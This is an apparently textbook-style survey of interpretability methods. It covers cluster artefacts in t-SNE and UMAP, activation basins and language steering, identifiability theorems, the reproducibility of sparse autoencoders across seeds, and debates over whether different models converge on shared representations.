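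Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, give an example in which t-SNE does better than PCA on ten well-separated groups generated in ten dimensions. The groups overlapped in the PCA plot but stayed separate in the t-SNE plot. Because all the groups were equally far apart in the data, their relative positions in the t-SNE plot meant nothing. Coda and colleagues also warn that t-SNE can create false clusters in weakly grouped data if its early stage, which temporarily strengthens the attraction between neighbours, runs too long.

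Biologists have had a similar argument about plots of single cells. Chari and Pachter (2023) called such plots "specious" and compared making them to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this criticism relies on inadequate measures of quality. A plot can distort distances badly and still keep cells of the same type together. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a plot can help find candidate groups even if it is useless for judging how separate they are.

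### Basins in activation space

With activations, researchers can look for groups without drawing a plot, by observing how the network's own layers treat the space between two points. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, did this for several models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took an activation $x$ and a perpendicular direction $u$ of length one, and followed the circle

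$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right).$$

Every point on this circle has the same length as $x$, so only the direction changes. Finlayson and colleagues passed each point through a block of layers and measured the speed of the output, meaning how far it moves for a small change in $\theta$. Where the speed is low, the layers pull nearby points together, and they call such a region an attracting basin. Natural activations lay in basins, and the speed peaked about 90 degrees away on either side.

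They then drew circles through pairs of natural activations, taken from random positions in web text and other documents. After several layers, a region of high speed separated the two activations, so the layers were pushing them apart.

The experiment compared natural activations with two kinds of synthetic activation. The first kind was drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations. The second was made by shuffling each coordinate separately across the natural activations, which keeps each coordinate's values but destroys the links between coordinates. Synthetic activations also lay in basins, but pairs of them generally lay in the same basin.

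Barrier height alone was enough to distinguish natural pairs from synthetic ones. Each score below is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Synthetic activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean and covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

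The speeds around natural and synthetic activations look alike in a single layer and differ only over several layers. Natural activations usually grow longer as they pass through the network, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers before gradually starting to grow at the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unnatural activations towards natural regions.

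### Switching from English to Chinese

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether basins affect behaviour by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's mean layer 16 activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text. In their examples, English, Chinese and Greek activations each lay in a separate basin, and moving an English activation into the Chinese basin made the model produce Chinese.

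This suggests a way to set the strength of steering. For each activation, they chose the strength that took it to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, instead of adding the same vector every time. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese, over 10,000 positions in each kind of text.

| How the strength was set | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
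| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adapted to the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin beat the tuned vector by one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other text. The gains are statistically significant but small, and on Wikipedia most of the possible improvement was still not achieved. The match between basins and languages is also less surprising than it looks, because a barrier is a place where the later activations change quickly, and they have to do so near any point on a path where the output switches from English to Chinese.

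### Whether a basin is a cluster

Under the cluster assumption, a cluster is a region where data are dense, and the best prediction is the same throughout it. Shafran and colleagues come closer to this definition, because they fit their regions to where activations lie. Finlayson and colleagues define basins by what later layers do, and they measured stretching rather than density.

A basin almost automatically meets the second half of the definition, because the layers pull its points together and so tend to give them similar outputs. But it may not meet the first half. Suppose activations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the layers stretch the part from 4.5 to 5.5 tenfold and leave the rest unchanged. There are two basins with a barrier between them, but no gap in the original activations. After the layers, the middle tenth of the data covers ten units instead of one, so it is a tenth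 as dense as the data on either side, and the network has made the groups itself. Measuring density before and after a block of layers would show whether something similar happens in language models.

A barrier between two activations also doesn't show that they belong to separate pieces. They could lie on one connected surface, like two distant poses of the turntable cup, with the circular path between them leaving the surface and returning to it. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), da Silva and Heimersheim consider a related explanation for why small changes to an activation often have almost no effect. The layers may be moving activations back onto a low-dimensional manifold, which need not have separate parts.

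Barriers between random pairs also don't show that activations form groups, because the same result would appear if almost every activation had its own basin. The language basins are more like clusters, since many different texts share them, but Finlayson and colleagues found them along directions chosen to separate the languages. The weekdays are a clearer case, because Gupta and colleagues found seven groups in the activations themselves, as well as a step-like response to steering.

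### Controls for a claim of clustering

A null dataset resembles the data but has no groups, so it shows what a method produces when there is nothing to find. Irizarry gave UMAP 100 points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, and it split them into separate groups. Finlayson and colleagues' first kind of synthetic activation is such a null, and it shows that matching the mean and covariance of the natural activations is not enough to produce the barriers. But natural activations could differ from a normal distribution because they are curved rather than grouped. A stricter null would be connected and curved, such as the activations for a finely spaced series of temperatures. If barriers appeared throughout that series too, they would not be a sign of groups.

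Repeated runs show which features of a plot depend on the method's randomness. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets. On some, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, however, the false patterns hardly changed in 1,000 runs, because every run was fitting the same accidents in the sample. The data therefore have to change between runs too. Adding 1% or 5% noise before each run reduced the false patterns with little effect on plot quality. Researchers can also use a different random subset of the data for each run.

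The most direct control is to test for groups in the original space. Coda and colleagues recommend finding clusters there before drawing the plot. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) checks the neighbour weights before t-SNE or UMAP places any points. For each point, precision is the share of its weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall is the share of points with that label that the point is connected to. If both are high but the plot shows no groups, the problem is in the placement. For t-SNE, though, this check comes after the division that discards the added constant, so it cannot measure how strong the groups are.

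A gap along a single direction is better evidence, because projecting data onto a line never moves points further apart, so a gap on the line is also a gap in the full space. The direction has to be found on different examples from those used to test it. With 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any half of the points perfectly from the other half, even if the points are pure noise, but new points from the same noise would fill the gap.

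## Whether the true factors can be recovered from data

Different sets of factors can produce exactly the same data, so the data may not be enough to recover the true ones. Statisticians call factors identifiable if the data determine them, apart from details such as their order and scale. Separate groups, by contrast, leave gaps in the data that researchers can test for directly.

### Two factors and a rotation

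Suppose a photograph depends on two independent factors, $z_1$ for pose and $z_2$ for light, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is proportional to $\exp(-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. A generator that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$ can first rotate them back and then produce the same photographs with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from any number of photographs which pair is the true one. But changing the pose changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so neither is the pose. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a rotation like this to explain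 how a variational autoencoder can fit its data perfectly and still learn the wrong factors.

If the generator is linear, normally distributed factors are a special case because they can stay independent when rotated. Two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The rotated factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are no longer independent, because $u_2$ has to be zero when $u_1$ is at its maximum. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover factors from linear mixtures, but a nonlinear generator can hide it.

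### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to train networks on unlabelled images to produce "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows a single factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. Their theorem applies to any two or more independent factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$ that have a joint density. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but

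$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

almost everywhere. Every new factor therefore depends on every old one.

The proof converts each such factor into a standard normal variable by replacing its value with its percentile, and then the percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. It then applies a rotation whose matrix has no zero entries, and reverses the two conversions. By the chain rule, each derivative of $f$ is an entry of the rotation matrix multiplied by positive numbers, so it isn't zero.

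For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation in the middle step sends (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82). Raising only the second factor, to 0.9, moves the result to (0.50, 0.97). Both new factors have changed, although they too are independent and evenly spread. A representation that separates the old factors must therefore mix the new ones, and the data fit both sets of factors equally well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is true even with infinite data.

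The 2019 paper also tested six popular methods, all modified variational autoencoders. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections with known factors. They tried six settings for each method and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, enough that a run with a poor setting could outscore a run with a good one.

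Identifying good runs seemed to require knowing the true factors, because measures that don't need labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably track the scores. Good settings also transferred poorly between datasets. A setting chosen on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% when the scoring method also changed.

Models with higher scores did not reliably need fewer examples to learn new tasks, although this was one of the main reasons for wanting disentangled representations. Locatello and colleagues warn that the result might change with models that separate the factors better. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and reached the same main conclusions. The models were small networks trained mostly on synthetic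 images, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the theorem applies to networks of any size.

### What restores identifiability

The theorem covers every possible generator, including very contrived ones. It shows that any method that recovers the true factors has to rely on some assumption beyond their independence. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may come from generators with more structure. A learner biased toward simple generators could then recover the true factors. Training may also introduce a useful bias, as it seemed to when small transformers stored five hidden processes separately.

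Extra information can replace such a preference. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each example comes with an observed variable, such as a class label or a time, and that the factors are independent once that variable is known. Suppose that light always has a variance of 1, while pose has a variance of 1 in photographs of cups and 4 in photographs of cars. The rotated factors are still independent for the cups, but for the cars their covariance is $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, a correlation of 0.6, so the learner can reject them. With enough variation of this kind, the method recovers the factors up to their order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale for each. If the label changed only the factors' averages, the rotated factors would be independent in both classes, and the learner could not reject them.

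*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions instead and doesn't need the factors to be independent. It assumes that the generator is a polynomial that never gives two sets of factors the same image, and that the learner uses a polynomial of the same degree. With degree two and one factor $z$, the learned factor $\hat z$ and its square must both be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two. If $\hat z$ contained $z^2$, its square would contain $z^4$, so $\hat z$ can only be $z$ multiplied by a constant and shifted. With several factors, the same argument shows that each learned factor is a weighted sum of the true ones plus a constant.

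The learner can also be given a set of images in which one true factor is fixed while the others vary freely, such as turntable photographs taken with the lamp in one place. One learned factor is required to stay constant across this set. Its weights on the varying factors must then be zero, so it equals the fixed factor up to shift and scale. One such set for each true factor is enough to identify them all. For other smooth generators, the learner needs many sets per factor, each with the factor fixed at a different value, and the recovery is only approximate.

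### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can also make factors identifiable without labels or interventions, because when factors are active one at a time, the data points for each factor fall along a separate line.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Suppose each observation is $y = Aa$, where $A$ is a dictionary of $m$ vectors and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are nonzero. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, which is that two different lists $a$ of this kind never give the same $y$. This is equivalent to requiring that any $2k$ of the dictionary's vectors be linearly independent. For each possible set of $k$ active vectors, draw $k+1$ observations with random strengths, for a total of

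$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}.$$

Then, with probability one, any other dictionary of $m$ vectors that reproduces all the observations exactly, using at most $k$ vectors for each, differs from $A$ only in the order and scale of its vectors.

The case $k=1$ is easy to prove. Each observation is a multiple of one vector in $A$ and must also be a multiple of one vector in the alternative dictionary $B$. If two vectors in $A$ corresponded to the same vector in $B$, they would be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So the vectors in $A$ and $B$ match one to one.

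This is the most relevant result for SAEs, since they also describe activations as sparse sums, but SAEs don't meet its conditions. They reconstruct activations only approximately, and nobody knows the right size for the dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the spark condition is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries. With 16,384 vectors and 64 active at a time, $N$ is about $10^{182}$ observations. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem offers no guarantee for any realistic number. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique solution when there is one.

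### Training the same autoencoder twice

Researchers can't compare an SAE's dictionary with a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. They can check whether a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different seed, finds the same vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the vectors of two SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the vectors that detect a feature and for those that rebuild the activation. On the small model Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 32,000 vectors shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 vectors shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the vectors in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched vectors still had convincing descriptions, including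 one for abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. In SAEs with 16,384 vectors, also trained on Pythia 160M, matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The average rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. These figures conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because Song and colleagues averaged similarities instead of counting pairs above a threshold, compared only the vectors that rebuild the activation, used smaller dictionaries, and chose the settings that gave the most agreement.

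In the largest comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the vectors in one SAE had a match in another. About 52% of the vectors recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

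The threshold of 0.7, which they also used, is generous. Vectors up to about 46 degrees apart count as matches, so the rotated factors in the opening example would match the true ones. Fewer vectors recurred at stricter thresholds.

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can represent the same activation differently. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each activation may use two of these vectors. The activation (2, 1) is twice the first vector plus the second, and also the first vector plus 1.41 times the third. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the strengths assigned to its vectors are stable. The paper's standard SAEs on Pythia 160M had an average dictionary similarity of 0.81, but two SAEs that each used 40 vectors for a given activation had only about 23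 in common.

### Attempts to raise agreement

The design of the SAE makes a large difference. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 results for designs that use similar numbers of vectors per activation. HierarchicalTopK is a version of TopK trained for several values of $k$ at once.

| Design | Vectors used per activation | Variance explained | Vectors that recur in at least 95% of runs | Vectors that recur in at most 5% |
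|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the designs that agree more also reconstruct activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss of accuracy by pooling vectors from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with the vectors that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Other proposals include keeping dictionary vectors close to real activations, training on text the model wrote, and arranging the vectors in a fixed order of importance.

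Nelson and colleagues tried to meet the conditions for uniqueness more directly. They proved that an SAE is nearly identifiable if its error is low, its vectors are close to perpendicular whether or not they are active in the same input, and the combinations of active vectors are varied enough. On synthetic data, an SAE that allowed negative strengths, penalized overlapping vectors and used a more powerful encoder gave almost identical results from every seed. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths raised the number of active vectors shared between seeds from about 23 to 31 out of 40, but adding the penalty lowered it to about 28, and adding the new encoder lowered it further to about 22. This full version had the lowest reconstruction error of any they tried on Pythia, so they attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training it rather than to the encoder's capacity.

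Higher agreement between runs doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. PCA, for example, normally gives consistent results from run to run even when its components mix the true factors. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement, which seems right, because if two runs give incompatible dictionaries, at least one is wrong.

### Arbitrary factors or alternative descriptions

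Disagreement between SAEs could mean that the vectors are arbitrary, and that a different seed would have produced an equally plausible but unrelated list. It could also mean that different dictionaries describe the same underlying structure in different ways. Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list, which is compatible with either interpretation.

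A control experiment shows that the vectors can be arbitrary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, very few vectors recurred across seeds, though automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. In the trained GPT-2, about half the vectors recurred almost every time, so those vectors can't be arbitrary in this sense.

There is some evidence of shared structure among the vectors that do not recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable vectors from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs, with an F1 score of about 0.7. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable vectors also accounted for much of the variation among another's, but a large overlap is expected by chance. The unstable vectors effectively spread over 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace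 of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector.

Gerasimov and colleagues also showed how such instability can arise. In a synthetic dataset with 32 dimensions, 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the vectors for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the spark condition, and many sets of vectors can describe the plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains all instability in real models. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts could have a similar effect.

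Dictionary size may also explain why SAEs learn different dictionaries. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 160 vectors on synthetic data with 80 true features. The best-matching vectors had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the average similarity between two complete dictionaries was only 0.77. Each SAE had found nearly all the features, but the remaining vectors differed between SAEs.

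If several SAE vectors span a plane that stays the same across training seeds, a monitor can reliably measure how much of an activation lies in that plane. The label on any one of those vectors is much less reliable, because training with another seed would produce different vectors in the same plane.

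## Whether different models learn the same structure

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ in their individual vectors, but they still describe the same model. Comparing separately trained models is a harder test of the shared-factor assumption. If factors such as pose, topic and season are properties of the world, models trained on different data should each learn them, and explaining one model should help researchers understand others. If each model learns its own factors instead, researchers have to interpret every new model from scratch.

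### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a good enough model of either photographs or captions would recover the structure of the events behind them.

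*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis as the claim that all observations come from a single hidden space, with a separate generator for each kind of observation. In a sparse version, only a few hidden variables are active at a time. The restated hypothesis is a very strong form of the shared-factor assumption, because the same factors have to apply across many models as well as many inputs and tasks.

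Huh and colleagues first sorted 78 vision models by their performance on a standard set of tasks, and found that the most capable models represented photographs more similarly to one another than the weak ones did. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether each picture and its caption had the same nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also improved the match. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the low scores reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

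Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why different models might learn similar representations. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer are available to models that solve many tasks. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen as models get larger.

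They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world of separate events. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, its dot products become

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the same measure of similarity that puts the months in a circle. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions. A vision network and a language network then arrive at the same dot products.

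Real observations do not correspond one-to-one. Many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues concede that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Bangachev and colleagues add that a few thousand dimensions can reproduce the similarities of billions of items only if those similarities have a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that the similarities are this simple.

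### Two ways to compare models

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs, $K^A$ and $K^B$. Each entry is the dot product of two activations, after subtracting the model's average activation. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, treated as two long lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

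The directions with the most variance largely determine the result.

The other measure, shared nearest neighbours, finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model, then averages the fraction of these neighbours that the two models have in common. It ignores how far away the neighbours are and everything beyond the $k$-th neighbour.

CKA and the neighbour score can give opposite results. Suppose eight inputs form four close pairs. One model places the pairs along a line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and another places them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, both with equal gaps between pairs. Every input's nearest neighbour is its partner in both models, so the neighbour score for $k=1$ is perfect. But the two orders are uncorrelated, so CKA is almost zero. Now suppose 1,000 inputs form the same two distant groups of 500 in both models, but each model arranges the members of each group independently.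 CKA is close to 1, while the models' lists of ten nearest neighbours overlap by only about 2%.

### Why unrelated models score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate these scores. Suppose two models assign independent random numbers to every input. If they have many more dimensions than there are inputs, each input's activation is nearly perpendicular to every other's. Both tables of dot products then have large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so the tables look alike even though the models have nothing in common.

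The effect is weaker with fewer dimensions but still present. If each coordinate has a variance of one, the expected squared covariance between a coordinate of one model and a coordinate of the other is $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs. There are $d_Ad_B$ such pairs, so the expected sum of their squared covariances is $d_Ad_B/(n-1)$ instead of zero.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all random pairings of the two models' inputs as

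$$\frac{\sqrt{e_Ae_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the models' effective dimensions on these inputs. The effective dimension is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components, so variance spread equally over ten directions gives 10. For independent, normally distributed numbers in $d$ dimensions, the formula gives about $d/(n+d)$.

The chance level for shared neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, because each of the $k$ inputs on one model's list has that probability of being on the other's by chance. The table shows both chance levels for 1,024 inputs, the number used in the Wikipedia comparison.

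| Dimensions of each random representation | Chance CKA | Chance overlap of ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

A neighbour score of 0.16 is therefore about 16 times the chance level, while a CKA of 0.5 could arise by chance. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance CKA is lower than in the table.

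Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 768 would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but the best score is still chosen from more pairs when the models are deeper.

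Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one model's activations in place, randomly reassign the other's to the wrong inputs (in the same way for every layer), and again find the best score over all pairs of layers. Many repetitions show what the whole procedure produces when there is no relationship. If only about 5% of shuffles score above $\tau$, a real score $s$ becomes

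$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a perfect score remains 1. On unrelated artificial data, the corrected scores stayed at about zero at every width and depth tested.

### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the corrected scores did not increase systematically with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models matched in which inputs were close together but not in how close they were. Comparisons of video and language models gave similar results.

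They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on the same local neighbourhoods but not on the same global geometry. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same global geometry must have the same neighbours, but models can have the same neighbours without having the same global geometry.

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the shuffled threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. For example, if a small pair of models has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger pair has 0.45 and 0.30, the corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.21. The trend reverses, even if the larger pair's best-matching layers have a low chance level.

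Something similar happened in real models. The correction changed the correlation between CKA and language-model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth, the corrected and uncorrected trends had the same sign in all four families they tested, though two of those families had only three sizes each, which is very little evidence for a trend. The results also depended on how they rescaled the activations. In the BLOOMZ family at middle depth, another common rescaling method turned strong positive trends into strong negative ones, both for CKA and for shared neighbours. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging globally, and the correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence for the neighbour trend than it appears.

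### Shared links without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since shared neighbours are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, You and colleagues counted the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The count gives a global measure that ignores distances.

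All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a strictness setting of 0.1, a link whose two lengths differ by 10% counts for 39% of its value, and at the stricter setting of 0.01 it counts for almost nothing. The neighbour score kept 39% of its value at the first setting and 6% at the second, while the tree score kept 35% and 5%. Any mismatch in length lowers these scores, but their increase with model size also faded. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

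The global half of this conclusion is doubtful, because the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score for $k=1$. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left that link out, adding it and removing a longer link from the resulting loop would make the tree shorter. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links usually overlapped more than chance would predict, but with no established trend with size.

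The order of distances, from smallest to largest, also differs between the models. Shi and colleagues tried to convert one model's distances into the other's with a straight-line formula, and then with any formula that preserved their order. Allowing these other formulas explained almost none of the disagreement left by the straight line.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they count as harmless. The comparison also depends on the choice of inputs, because two models can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another. These disputes support the paper's argument, since much of the conflict disappears once the measure behind each claim is specified. The studies agree that neighbours match more often than chance and that distances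 match less well.

### Near neighbours in a larger collection

Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, which is a coarse standard of similarity. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections and found that the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collections, a vision model might match a car with one in the same pose, while a language model matches it with a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection.

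Some of the fall is expected from a stricter test, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Shi and colleagues similarly found that, on photographs, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, while copies of a small language model trained from different seeds kept almost all of their overlap with each other.

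Whether stronger language models agree more with the vision model also depends on how fine the comparison is. With a million items and ten neighbours, they no longer did. Even with 1,024 items, recent language models did not continue the original trend when Koepke and colleagues measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### Shared attributes as the cause

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis. In their account, each input has a short list of attributes that is the same for every model. Models differ in the direction and strength they give each attribute, and limited training data add noise. If the directions overlap little and the noise is small, two inputs have similar activations when they share many attributes. An input will then have similar neighbours in all good models, though the distances between inputs can differ.

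To test this, they trained SAEs on 30 representations of captioned photographs and looked for neighbours using the SAEs' feature strengths instead of the original activations. Agreement usually increased, especially between image and text models. Language models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. Their disagreement shrank roughly with the inverse square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would. This remained true when they compared only words of one grammatical type.

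These results fit the account, but other explanations are possible. Subtracting the average activation also increased agreement for every pair of models, so some of the SAEs' benefit may come from cleaning up the activations rather than from finding attributes. Higher agreement on common words would follow from any theory in which models learn more accurately from more examples.

Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' account of width. They argue that real activations are not random numbers, and that wider models may agree more because they have room for attribute directions that overlap less. This could well add to real agreement, but the correction is still needed, because shuffling uses the models' actual activations, with all their structure, and the formula for average chance CKA holds for any activations.

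### The world or the training data

Two models' representations can agree because both models learned the same structure in the world, were trained on similar data, or have similar designs. Shuffling the pairing of inputs between the models doesn't distinguish these causes, because it removes the agreement in all three cases.

The measured similarity between models can depend heavily on how the comparison is designed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. An untrained network can give similar activations to texts that share words, so two language models may agree for reasons that have little to do with what they learned. Comparing a vision model's activations on pictures with a language model's activations on captions avoids most of this problem, because the inputs share no pixels or words.

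Comparing vision models with language models does not remove the influence of shared training data. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take and publish, and language models learn from what people chose to write, often about the same things. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories "expected from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that people also influence models because researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do.

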